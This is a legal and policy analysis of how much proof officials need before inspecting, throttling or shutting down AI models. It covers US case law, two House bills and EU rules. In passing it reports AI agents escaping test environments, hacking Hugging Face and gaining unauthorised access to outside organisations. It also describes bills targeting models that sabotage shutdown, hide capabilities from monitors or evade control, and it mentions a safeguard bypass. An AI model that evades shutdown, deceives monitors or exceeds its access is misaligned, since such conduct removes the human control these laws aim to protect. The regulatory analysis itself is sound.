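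The D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Judge J. Skelly Wright pointed out that a hurricane can endanger a town and still leave it unscathed. He described danger as "reciprocal elements of risk and harm, or probability and severity", so a small chance of a grave harm can endanger the public as much as a large chance of a lesser one. The threshold formula gives much the same result: when the harm averted is far larger than the harm a false alarm would cause, doubling the harm averted roughly halves the threshold.

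Wright also compared the lead provision with a stricter one in the same Act. Before the EPA could list a pollutant for national air-quality standards, it had to find that the pollutant "has an adverse effect" on health, which he read as actual harm. He thought the stricter requirement reasonable because a listing was more disruptive, forcing every state to draw up a plan and carry it out. Drafters of AI law could likewise keep one standard of proof for several measures but require facts that are harder to prove for the more severe ones.

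Wright also held in *Ethyl* that whether something endangers the public is partly a question of policy, and that the EPA did not have to prove danger the way it would prove an ordinary fact. This should worry developers. If judges took the same view of an AI statute, the standard of proof might apply only to the underlying facts, leaving the official free to judge how large the risk was. A legislature that wants the standard to also cover the size of the risk should write that into the statute.

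The U.S. Supreme Court was stricter in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Benzene causes leukaemia, but the evidence came from much higher exposures. OSHA presumed that no level of a carcinogen was safe and left it to industry to prove otherwise. The Court struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure at the old limit presented a significant risk of serious illness. Only two other Justices joined that passage, but four of the nine, including Stevens, agreed that OSHA had to find a significant risk.

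Stevens's test sets the standard of proof at "more likely than not" and the trigger at "a significant risk", whose probability can be far below 50%. He considered a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly insignificant, but said a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly breathing gasoline vapour would be fatal. He added that the requirement was not "a mathematical straitjacket", and that OSHA could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. An agency could therefore meet the test by showing a 51% chance that a one-in-a-thousand risk exists.

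The period the risk covers also matters. An industry witness had estimated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. For each worker, that is a risk of one in 90,000 a year but one in 2,000 over a 45-year career, which is half the level that Stevens thought might be significant. An AI statute that sets a level of risk needs to specify whether it means the risk per month, per year or over the life of the model.

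Stevens's test can also produce perverse results. Suppose a statute let the government halt any AI model that more likely than not carried at least a 1% annual risk of catastrophe. Experts think there is a 60% chance that model A carries a 1% risk and a 40% chance that it carries none. They think there is a 40% chance that model B carries a 5% risk and a 60% chance that it carries none. The average risk is 0.6% for A and 2% for B, but the government could halt only A.

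A statute could use the average instead, but then an official could again act on a hunch about a terrible disaster, since a one-in-50 chance that a model is certain to cause a disaster also averages 2%. Stevens's test is safer for a long halt because it requires officials to produce evidence that the risk exists. The average is more useful for a short suspension, since officials should briefly stop a model like B while they find out which estimate is right.

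### The triggers in the two House bills

The two House bills together contain four kinds of trigger, each leading to a different measure. Neither bill states a trigger as a probability.

| Trigger | Wording | What it would lead to |
|---|---|---|
| An event that has happened | "determines that a covered incident has occurred" | An order from the Secretary of Homeland Security, up to shutdown (AI Kill Switch Act) |
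| A breach of a rule | "has occurred, is occurring, or is about to occur" | A lawsuit by the Attorney General (AI Kill Switch Act) |
| A present risk | "evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident" | Graduated measures that developers might have to be able to take (AI Kill Switch Act) |
| An imminent risk | "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" | Suspension or restriction by the Secretary of Commerce (FRONTIER Act) |

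An event is usually easier to prove than a risk because it leaves records and requires no forecast. The AI Kill Switch Act defines "covered incident" broadly enough to include some events before anyone is hurt. An incident qualifies if someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the AI system down, if the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or if it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The only other kind of covered incident is unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.

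The Secretary could act against a model that switched off part of its developer's monitoring in ordinary use. If a model gave a tester useful advice on growing a pathogen, that would not count as grounds for action, because the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Even if an ordinary user had received the advice, the Secretary might have to wait for 10 deaths, unless the model had disobeyed its developer's instructions in a way that counted as a loss of control.

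The exclusion exists because testers provoke bad behaviour deliberately, and developers would test less if the results could get a model shut down. But a test may be the only warning before an attack, and under this trigger the Secretary could not act on it.

Other parts of the definition would be hard to prove, or too easy. A model that never mentions a capability may be concealing it, or nobody may have asked. A chatbot that flatters people because its training rewarded flattery could count as pursuing an unintended goal, and the bill sets no minimum seriousness for that. The Secretary could also meet the trigger months after an incident, even if the developer had fixed its cause, because the incident would still have occurred. In all these cases the main safeguard would be the rule that an order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". It would be better to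 also require evidence that the incident could happen again.

The "credible risk" wording appears only in the part of the bill about technical capability. The Secretary would have to consider requiring developers to be able to throttle, restrict or suspend a system when there is evidence of a credible risk. A developer might therefore have to build these controls for use at an early warning, while the Secretary could order their use only after an incident. Drafters could close this gap by letting the Secretary order throttling on a credible risk and keeping "has occurred" as the standard for a shutdown.

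A breach of a rule is often the easiest trigger to prove. Developers would have 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it, and a few dated emails could show that a developer missed the deadline. But the developer of a harmless model may also report late, so a late report is a good reason for a fine but a poor reason for a halt. A dangerous model's developer may also comply with every rule, and legislators can't write a rule against a danger they haven't foreseen.

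A test result would be a better reason to intervene if the rule were about what the model can do. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a voluntary framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI that sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. A model crosses one of the red lines if it makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on a model's development or release. If a statute made such lines binding, a test result could prove a breach before anyone was harmed, provided the lines were in the right places and the tests measured what they were supposed to.

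Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could act on a risk before any incident and could use test results as evidence, but would have to prove much more. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things: helps to develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act like murder or theft; or evades the control of its developer or user.

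The bill does not define "material", and much depends on how judges read it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, while a one-in-ten chance of killing 60 amounts to six. Judges who followed *Ethyl* would treat the first risk as material because the harm is so grave, but judges who took "material" to mean a probability of at least 5% would accept only the second. The sponsors could settle this by stating in the bill that a graver harm lowers the probability required.

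The words "single incident" also exclude harm spread over many incidents. A model that carried out a thousand separate thefts of $2 million each would do $2 billion of damage without meeting the definition. In the lead case, by contrast, the EPA could consider how lead from exhaust added to the lead from other sources in people's blood.

### What "imminent" adds

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act requires an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This is broader than the ordinary meaning of "imminent" (about to happen), because a risk can be present long before the harm. Read literally, the definition excludes very little. If a model can already guide a novice through making a pathogen, the risk exists today, even if an attack would take a year to prepare.

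A developer's lawyer would answer that Congress must have meant something by "imminent". The lawyer could point to another clause that lets the Secretary skip advance notice if "the imminence of the catastrophic risk forecloses" it. If some imminent risks leave time for notice and others do not, imminence seems to be about time. The lawyer could also cite the Eighth Circuit, which read "endangering" alone in a water-pollution law as a lesser risk than "imminent and substantial endangerment". Congress has also been wary of emergency powers before. Stevens noted in the Benzene case that it had refused to give the Secretary of Labor unilateral power to shut down plants over an imminent danger.

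The best reason to require imminence is to reserve drastic powers for cases in which slower or milder measures would fail. For that purpose, officials need to know when the last chance to prevent the harm will pass, which can be long before the harm occurs. Suppose a developer plans to publish a model's weights (the files that let anyone run it) on Friday, and an attack using the model would take 18 months to prepare. In her July 2026 article *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Michelle Lopes Maldonado points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so the best time to intervene is before publication. If the statute made officials wait until the attack was close, they would miss their only chance to prevent it, which ends on Friday.

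A drafter could define a harm as imminent if waiting for the ordinary procedure to finish would probably remove the last practical chance to prevent it. That would cover a release planned for Friday, but not a disaster expected in six months if a hearing next week could still lead to an order in time.

A loose definition does less damage where the measure is mild. As Zhang and colleagues explain, California's SB 53 requires developers to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". A developer who reads "imminent" too broadly will file an unnecessary report.

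### Danger beyond what is already available

Maldonado argues that before the government restricts an American model whose weights are private, it should show that no open-weight or foreign model already has the same dangerous capability. If one does, the restriction would not improve security and would push users towards models that no US authority can patch, monitor or switch off. In June, after a technique for getting past Fable's safeguards had alarmed the government, Anthropic argued that other models already in use could reproduce it.

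Whether a halt is worth its cost can depend on what attackers would do without the model. Suppose attackers using a model have a 2% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, an average of $200 million a year, and a halt would cost $50 million a year. The halt would be worth its cost if it stopped the attackers entirely. But if they would switch to an open-weight model that gave them a 1.8% chance, the halt would prevent only $20 million of damage a year on average, which is less than it would cost.

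Congress has required this kind of comparison before. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA could not prohibit a fuel additive until it found that the likely replacement would not endanger public health "to the same or greater degree". The D.C. Circuit noted that this was the only conclusion the statute expressly required the EPA to "find" before regulating an additive on health grounds.

The FRONTIER Act contains a narrower version. A model's help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", and the bill excludes information that the public can get in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer could defend a model by pointing to a textbook that contains the same information, but not to a rival's chatbot. The exclusion does not mention help that goes beyond information, such as debugging an attack program, so a developer might argue that such help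 is "publicly available" if a rival's model offers it.

Lawmakers have a sound reason to ignore rival models. If two American companies sold models that gave the same dangerous help, each could cite the other's model in its defense, and the government could stop neither. It should be able to act against both together. It can't do that with a foreign model or with weights that thousands of people have already downloaded, so Maldonado is right to single those out, and the bill's exclusion goes too far by covering them too.

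Comparing a model's danger with that of other available models makes sense only where one model can substitute for another. For example, an attacker who already has good instructions from one model gains little by getting them from a second. But each model that escapes its developer's control adds to the danger, so stopping one helps even if others are still running. A developer should therefore not be able to defend a model by showing that a competitor's has escaped too.

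Maldonado's rule would also be hard to apply, because officials can't test every model to prove that none matches the one they want to restrict. A more practical rule would let the developer name the closest equivalent and have the same testers try both. If novices completed 30% of a dangerous procedure with the developer's model and 28% with an open-weight equivalent, a restriction would achieve little. If they completed only 5% with the open-weight model, the developer's model would add most of the danger, even if an expert could do the procedure with either.

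## Ordering an inspection

Anyone can pay to use a public AI model and test it, but only the developer has the logs, the internal test results, the version without a safety filter and the staff who know what has gone wrong before. Officials will therefore often need an inspection before they can prove that a statute's trigger has been met, and they could rarely order one if they first had to prove that the model was dangerous.

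US regulators can legally get this material in three ways. They can inspect a firm when it is due for inspection under a neutral plan, demand its documents to check that it is obeying the law, or search its premises when they have specific evidence of a violation. Only the third requires suspicion of the firm itself.

### What US courts require

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches and allows warrants only on probable cause. In 1963 Roland Camara refused to let a housing inspector into his San Francisco flat without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court held that the inspector needed a warrant but did not need evidence about Camara's flat in particular. Nobody outside a building can see faulty wiring, so a city that needed evidence about each flat before inspecting it would miss most of the hazards.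 A judge could issue the warrant if the city had reasonable standards for inspecting the area, based for example on the age of the buildings or the time since the last inspection.

The Court applied the same reasoning to businesses in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). A federal safety inspector had asked to inspect an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm, which had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner, Bill Barlow, turned the inspector away, and the Court agreed that the agency needed a warrant. But the agency could get one by showing that it had chosen the firm under a general plan "derived from neutral sources", such as how workers were spread across industries and how often it wanted to inspect each kind of business.

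An inspection plan for AI could select models by the computing power used to train them, their number of users and the time since their last inspection. There are so few frontier developers that a regulator might inspect all of them every year, on randomly chosen dates.

*Barlow's* also allowed a warrant based on specific evidence of an existing violation, without requiring probable cause in the criminal sense. In *West Point-Pepperell v. Donovan* (1982), a federal appeals court held that evidence supporting a reasonable suspicion of a violation was enough. American workplace inspections for cause therefore already use roughly the standard that an AI statute might adopt.

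Officials can get documents more easily. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to report in detail on how they were complying with an earlier order about their pricing. Justice Robert Jackson compared the agency to a grand jury, which can investigate on suspicion that someone is breaking the law "or even just because it wants assurance that it is not". The Court required that the inquiry be within the agency's authority, that the demand not be too indefinite, and that the information be reasonably relevant. In *United States v. Powell* (1964), a tax case, the Court added that judges should not enforce a demand made to harass someone or to put pressure on them in another dispute.

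The rule is so generous partly because nobody enters the building and partly because the company can object before it hands anything over. Los Angeles gave hotels no such chance to object. Its code required them to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail for six months. The Court struck the provision down in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that the police could search a hotel ten times a day for three months without finding a violation, and the owner would still risk jail by refusing. The Court held that, except in an emergency, a hotel must have a chance to take its objection to a neutral decision-maker before it faces a penalty. The police could guard the register in the meantime if they feared that someone would alter it. An AI statute could similarly require a developer to preserve its logs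 while a judge considers its objection.

### Whether frontier AI is "closely regulated"

In a few closely regulated industries, inspectors need no warrant. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a warrantless search of Joseph Burger's car junkyard in Brooklyn because junkyards were closely regulated. Police had asked for his licence and his record of vehicles, learned that he had neither, and then checked the cars and found stolen ones. A statute that allows such inspections must serve a substantial government interest, and warrantless inspections must be necessary to achieve it. The statute must also tell owners to expect inspections, define their scope and limit the inspectors' discretion.

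Frontier AI would probably not qualify as a closely regulated industry today. In *Patel* the Court counted only four such industries (liquor, guns, mining and junkyards) and refused to add hotels, although hotels needed licences and had to follow sanitation rules. AI developers in the United States do not even need a federal licence.

That answer may not last. One of the Court's reasons for excluding hotels was that nothing inherent in running one "poses a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". A developer of frontier models would find it harder to make that claim. Being a new industry would not protect developers either. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Court observed that if only long-regulated industries qualified, a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never qualify.

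The FRONTIER Act would bring the regulation of AI closer to that of the junkyards in *New York v. Burger*, which had comparable duties. A large developer could not operate a frontier model without paying a fee and keeping a current disclosure statement on file. It would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year.

Drafters would still do better to require a warrant or some other quick review by a judge. A warrant for a planned inspection requires no evidence against the developer, so it puts little burden on the government. It may also be hard to show that inspections without warrants are necessary, because a statute can require an AI developer to keep its logs for years, whereas a junkyard can get rid of a stolen car in an afternoon.

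### The EU AI Act: from suspicion to evaluation

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or belongs in the Act's most closely supervised class, models "with systemic risk". The Act does not define "reason to suspect", but the phrase seems close to reasonable suspicion, since an alert must describe the relevant facts and give the panel's reasons. The regulation that set up the panel (reproduced in Springlex, 2025) requires at least a simple majority of the members, or 31 of the 60, to vote for an alert.

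This standard binds the panel but not the AI Office, which can act without an alert and need not act after receiving one. The standard therefore does little to protect developers, and an alert is mainly a way for scientists to get the regulator's attention.

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents that the Act already requires developers to keep, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission does not have to suspect a violation. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. These conditions are much like those in *Morton Salt*.

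Article 92 goes further and lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The Office can do this to check compliance only if it has found the information from Article 91 insufficient. It can investigate systemic risks without that finding, and the article requires no particular level of suspicion, although it mentions a qualified alert as a typical reason. The results could support an order under Article 93 to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

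An evaluation can be intrusive. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to ask for the model's weights, the computers that run it and every level of access the developer's own employees have. The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of what the evaluators do. That stops the developer from learning the tests and preparing its next model for them, but it also removes the record that would show whether an evaluator had copied the weights. A better rule would have a third party keep the log and open it only if something went wrong.

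The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The detailed rules on evaluations followed on 10 August (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). According to the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, the requests went to more than thirty recipients (*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). Requests sent to so many developers at once resemble a routine inspection under a neutral plan.

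The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic that became public in October were closer to an inspection for cause. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. The scientific panel contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. That account, from 25 November, mentions no qualified alert or model evaluation.

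Some lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents at all, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. In the terms of *Morton Salt*, they argue that the inquiry is outside the agency's authority. The Commission can reasonably answer that Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from development as well as use, and that a breakout during testing is evidence of how well a developer does that. This answer is weaker for a model the developer has never released. Legislators who want inspectors to reach such models should say so explicitly, because a low standard of proof doesn't help an agency that lacks jurisdiction.

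The AI Office also lacks people and settled methods. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office will hold a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which outside experts work inside a developer for an extended period with access like an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* leaves several questions open, including how long evaluators should stay, what they may publish and who settles disputes over the scope of their work.

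### The two House bills

Under the FRONTIER Act, the licensed private auditors would do most of the inspecting. The largest developers would have to give their auditor timely access to "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information it reasonably needed. The auditor would report at least every six months. Under section 5(h), the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could require an extra assessment "at any time" if the Under Secretary decided it was necessary to validate earlier findings, check whether a developer had made the recommended corrections, or monitor a significant change in risk, for example after an incident. None of these purposes requires suspicion that the developer broke a rule.

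This is a sensible use of a low standard, but two details need work. The bill does not require a different auditor for an extra assessment meant to validate the first auditor's findings, so a firm might end up checking its own work. A developer that denied access could also face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, with no way to object before the penalty began to run. The developer could cite *Patel*, and the government might reply that a private auditor is not the government. But in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules. A right to ask a judge for a ruling within a few days would remove the second problem.

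A more serious gap in coverage is that Section 5(h) applies only to developers that, over the previous three years, took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier model from a developer of any size, but the bill gives the government no subpoena power or right of entry to inspect a smaller developer's model first. An official worried about such a model would have to rely on what the developer reported or go straight to a much harsher measure. Congress should extend the extra assessments to every developer whose models the Secretary could suspend.

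The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security conduct investigations and subpoena testimony and documents, and it sets no threshold for either power. Judges would probably apply the conditions in *Morton Salt*, which are enough for documents and testimony. But a subpoena for documents does not clearly entitle officials to run their own tests on a model, and the bill grants a general power to "conduct an investigation" without specifying what a developer must allow. The bill mentions "on-site inspection" only as a way to check that a developer has carried out an order. Such an inspection would come too late to inform the decision to issue that order, which may already have shut the model down.

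### Suspicion or no suspicion

In the earlier hypothetical example, an inspection cost $5 million and made sense once the probability of danger passed 5%. That threshold depends on how often inspectors find the danger when a model is dangerous. Suppose they find it one time in five, and officials halt the model if inspectors find the danger and otherwise do nothing. If halting a dangerous model leaves the public $500 million better off, inspecting one is worth $100 million on average. The threshold is 5% because the inspection costs 5% of that amount. If inspectors found the danger four times in five, the threshold would fall to 1.25%.

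Suppose that 2% of frontier models are dangerous and officials know nothing else about a particular one. Inspecting it brings an average gain of $2 million with the weaker inspectors and $8 million with the better ones. Inspection without suspicion is therefore worth its $5 million cost only with the better inspectors. If a leaked email raises the probability that the model is dangerous to 10%, even the weaker inspectors are worth sending.

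If giving inspectors access to the weights added a one-in-1,000 chance of a theft that would do $10 billion of harm, the average cost of the inspection would rise by $10 million. The threshold for the weaker inspectors would then be 15%. Inspectors therefore have good reason to read documents and test the model through its ordinary interface first, and to ask for the weights only when those methods cannot answer the question. Trade secrets need protection too, but an inspector can often examine them on the developer's premises without taking a copy.

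The best argument for requiring suspicion is that an official would find it harder to pick on a company if he at least had to point to facts. Even an inspection that finds nothing takes up engineers' time, worries customers and exposes secrets, and an official who needs no reason can order another one the next month.

But a rule that always required suspicion would give developers another reason to avoid tests that might count against them, and the most careful companies would face the most inspections. The regulator would also be unable to order an inspection until it heard of a problem. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business daily Yicai.

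A neutral plan largely addresses both concerns, because it lets inspectors in without requiring suspicion but does not let an official choose the target. The plan can also include events that trigger an inspection regardless of the developer, such as a major new release or a reported breakout. An agency should be able to demand documents on the terms of *Morton Salt*. Officials then need reasonable suspicion only to single out one developer, outside the plan, for an intrusive inspection of its systems or weights.

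The statute should define that suspicion as requiring specific facts about the particular model or developer that an outsider could check later, rather than leaving judges to supply a probability. Judges in the surveys put reasonable suspicion at 30% or 42% on average, and a threshold that high would force inspectors to ignore many warnings worth checking. Guidance could state that a one-in-ten chance of serious danger may be enough.

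### How misuse would show

Inspectors who were harassing a company would probably visit it more often than they visited rivals with similar models, and the visits might come soon after the company had criticised the government or refused a contract. They might ask for things that have nothing to do with safety, such as customer lists or employees' political messages. They might keep an inspection open for months after its stated questions had been answered. The company's secrets might turn up at a competitor or in an unrelated prosecution.

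Inspection results are also evidence, as the results of police stops were in New York. A regulator could compare how often its inspections for cause find a real problem at each developer. But there are very few developers. If one inspection in ten normally finds something, a company has a 59% chance of passing five in a row (0.9⁵), so five fruitless inspections prove very little. An outside reviewer would also have to read the reasons that officials wrote down before each inspection and check whether they include particular facts or just repeat stock phrases.

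Neither House bill would require anyone to collect this information. The FRONTIER Act requires a report to Congress twice a year on emergency orders but not on extra assessments, and the AI Kill Switch Act requires a report only after an order. The EU AI Act requires slightly more reporting. After a qualified alert, the AI Office must tell the board of member states' representatives about any measure it takes, including requests for information and evaluations. Congress could require the agency to record the reasons, length and result of every inspection for cause. It could also have an inspector general review the full records and publish the totals.

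## Throttling a system or restricting its use

An inspection takes up a developer's time but leaves the model running as before. Throttling and restriction are the mildest measures that ordinary users would notice. An official who has found something worrying but can't yet prove much will often want to use one of them, so legislators have to decide whether these measures should require less proof than a shutdown.

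### What each measure costs users

The AI Kill Switch Act has the most detailed list of such measures. It might require a developer to be able to lower a model's inference rate (how fast it produces answers), cut its computing power, limit access to it, disable one of its capabilities, or move services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. It would also require the developer to be able to block a particular account, user or "use pattern".

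Slowing a model delays every user, including the great majority who pose no danger. It helps most when the harm depends on volume, as when someone is using a model to run thousands of cyberattacks at once. It does almost nothing about a person who needs ten good answers on growing a pathogen, because the answers are just as useful if they arrive slowly.

Disabling a capability harms the people who use it. If a developer switched off detailed answers on virology, most users would never notice, but a vaccine laboratory might lose its best research tool. However, testers can check whether the capability is gone.

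Blocking one account doesn't affect other users, though the blocked person may lose a job. It requires evidence about that person as well as about the model, and a determined attacker can open another account. Blocking a whole group is less precise, since most of its members will have done nothing suspicious, and it can end up blocking everyone, as the June directive against Anthropic's models did. A developer that cannot check its users' citizenship can obey an order to block foreigners only by blocking all users.

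If a developer goes back to an earlier version, users lose only the improvements made since then, which may be a few months of progress. This is possible only if the developer has kept the old version ready to run and customers' software still works with it. The change is pointless if the old version has the same dangerous ability, and it may bring back security flaws that the new version had fixed.

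### How a throttle turns into a halt

The cost of throttling can rise very suddenly. Suppose a model can complete 100 jobs an hour and users submit 80. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where jobs arrive at random and vary in length, the average time from submission to completion, in hours, is

1 / (capacity − demand).

| Cut in capacity | Jobs the model can complete per hour | Average time per job |
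|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 3 minutes |
| 10% | 90 | 6 minutes |
| 15% | 85 | 12 minutes |
| 18% | 82 | 30 minutes |
| 20% or more | 80 or fewer | Keeps growing until users give up |

Real AI services run on many machines and turn some users away at busy times, so their figures would differ. But a cut that barely affects a quiet service can still make a busy one useless, and an official who orders "a 20% throttle" may not know whether the service is quiet or busy. An order should therefore set a maximum waiting time as well as a cut in capacity, and it should let hospitals and emergency services go first.

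### The same proof for every measure in the House bills

The graduated framework in the AI Kill Switch Act calls for measures "calibrated to the severity and immediacy" of the risk, but it sets the same standard of proof for all of them, from slowing a model to shutting it down. Each requires "evidence of a credible risk", and the bill does not specify how strong that evidence must be. Only the word "credible" addresses the likelihood of harm, so a remote chance of a grave and immediate disaster could warrant the harshest measure.

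If the Secretary of Homeland Security decided not to require this framework, developers would need just four controls: stopping the model from producing answers, ending users' access, blocking particular accounts or uses, and shutting the model down. Three of the four stop the model for everyone. The Secretary could probably still order a throttle after an incident, but a developer that had never built one could not apply it quickly. In practice, the only options might then be to block particular accounts or uses, or to stop the model for everyone.

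Users would have little protection. The developer would have to tell them about an order where practicable, but only the developer could ask the Secretary to reconsider it or challenge it in court. A hospital that lost access would depend on the developer's willingness to contest the order.

The FRONTIER Act allows much more precise orders. Under section 8(a)(3), an order may cover any part of a model's development, deployment or internal use, including its use by certain people, for certain purposes or through certain channels, and may depend on safeguards. The Secretary of Commerce could, for example, forbid a developer from providing answers on virology to customers whose identity it has not checked, until a particular filter is working. An order would cover later modifications of the model unless it provided otherwise, but would not automatically cover earlier versions, so users could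 often switch to one.

But a narrow order and a total suspension have the same trigger, an imminent catastrophic risk. If a model's answers on virology present such a risk, so does any deployment that includes them. Evidence for the narrow order would therefore usually support a total suspension too, and section 8(a) does not direct the Secretary to prefer the narrow order.

Two other rules give the Secretary reason to keep an order narrow. Section 8(g) requires the Secretary to lift an order to the extent that doing so would not present an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer facing a total suspension could apply to have it lifted for everything except virology, and the Secretary would have 14 days to decide. Judges may also object when an agency ignores an obvious alternative. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected a safety agency's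 decision to drop a rule on automatic seatbelts and airbags, partly because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. It would be better for section 8(a) itself to limit an order to what the evidence supports.

Using one trigger for every intervention also rules out mild ones when each individual harm is small. The Secretary could not even slow down a model that was stealing modest sums from thousands of people, because no single theft would be large enough.

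### The European rules

The EU AI Act varies the standard of proof with the measure, but for general-purpose models it requires more proof for a milder measure than for a more severe one. Under Article 93, the Commission may, where "necessary and appropriate", request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk, an evaluation of the model must also have raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. The article sets no such condition for taking the model off the market.

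A "substantiated concern" implies evidence that someone else could examine but not a finding that harm is likely, so the standard seems close to "reasonable grounds to believe." Read literally, Article 93 would require an evaluation before the Commission could ask for a mitigation such as a better filter, but not before it restricted the model.

The Commission would struggle to defend that reading in court, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate and a restriction is hardly "necessary" if a filter would be enough. A recital to the Act (reproduced in Springlex, 2024) also gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance regulation, including a statement of the grounds for a measure and, unless the matter is too urgent, a chance to respond before it is taken. Even so, legislators elsewhere should not copy the wording. So far, the Commission's best-known steps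 against developers of these models have been requests for information.

Under Article 79, a national authority with "sufficient reason to consider" that an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate the system. If the evaluation shows that the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority must give the operator no more than 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the operator does not do enough in that time, the authority must take provisional measures to restrict the system, ban it or remove it from the national market.

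This sequence is sensible because something like suspicion is enough to start an evaluation, but a provisional restriction requires both a breach and a failure to correct it, which gives the operator a chance to find the cheapest repair. The last step is weaker because a provisional restriction can become settled without any new evidence. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, and if none of them objects within three months, the Act treats the measure as justified. The period is 30 days for practices that the Act bans outright.

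Authorities have had few duties to enforce this way so far. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. It also banned systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and this ban may provide some early cases. National authorities will not handle all of these cases, because the AI Office alone now supervises AI systems inside the largest platforms, such as Instagram and YouTube, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

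The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, offers a faster route. It reached AI chatbots directly on 31 August 2026, when the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. OpenAI must comply with the strictest rules by January 2027 (Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026)). Article 70 of the Act lets the Commission order interim measures while it investigates such a service. The Commission needs a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the case looks sound on a first examination, and urgency "due to the risk of serious damage" to users. Under Recital 142, the power is meant to prevent developments that would be hard to reverse through a final decision.

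Article 70 does not require the damage to be irreversible. The Digital Markets Act, a related competition law, is stricter because its Article 24 requires a risk of "serious and irreparable damage". A company that asks an EU judge to suspend an official measure must also show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, according to a ruling on BAILII, an online law library. The Commission can therefore impose an interim measure under Article 70 more easily than the company can get it suspended before trial.

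A ban is much harder to obtain. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) describes the threshold as very high: essentially, the platform must have refused to remove illegal content, and a court must be involved. The proof required here rightly rises with the severity of the measure.

### TikTok Lite and Grok

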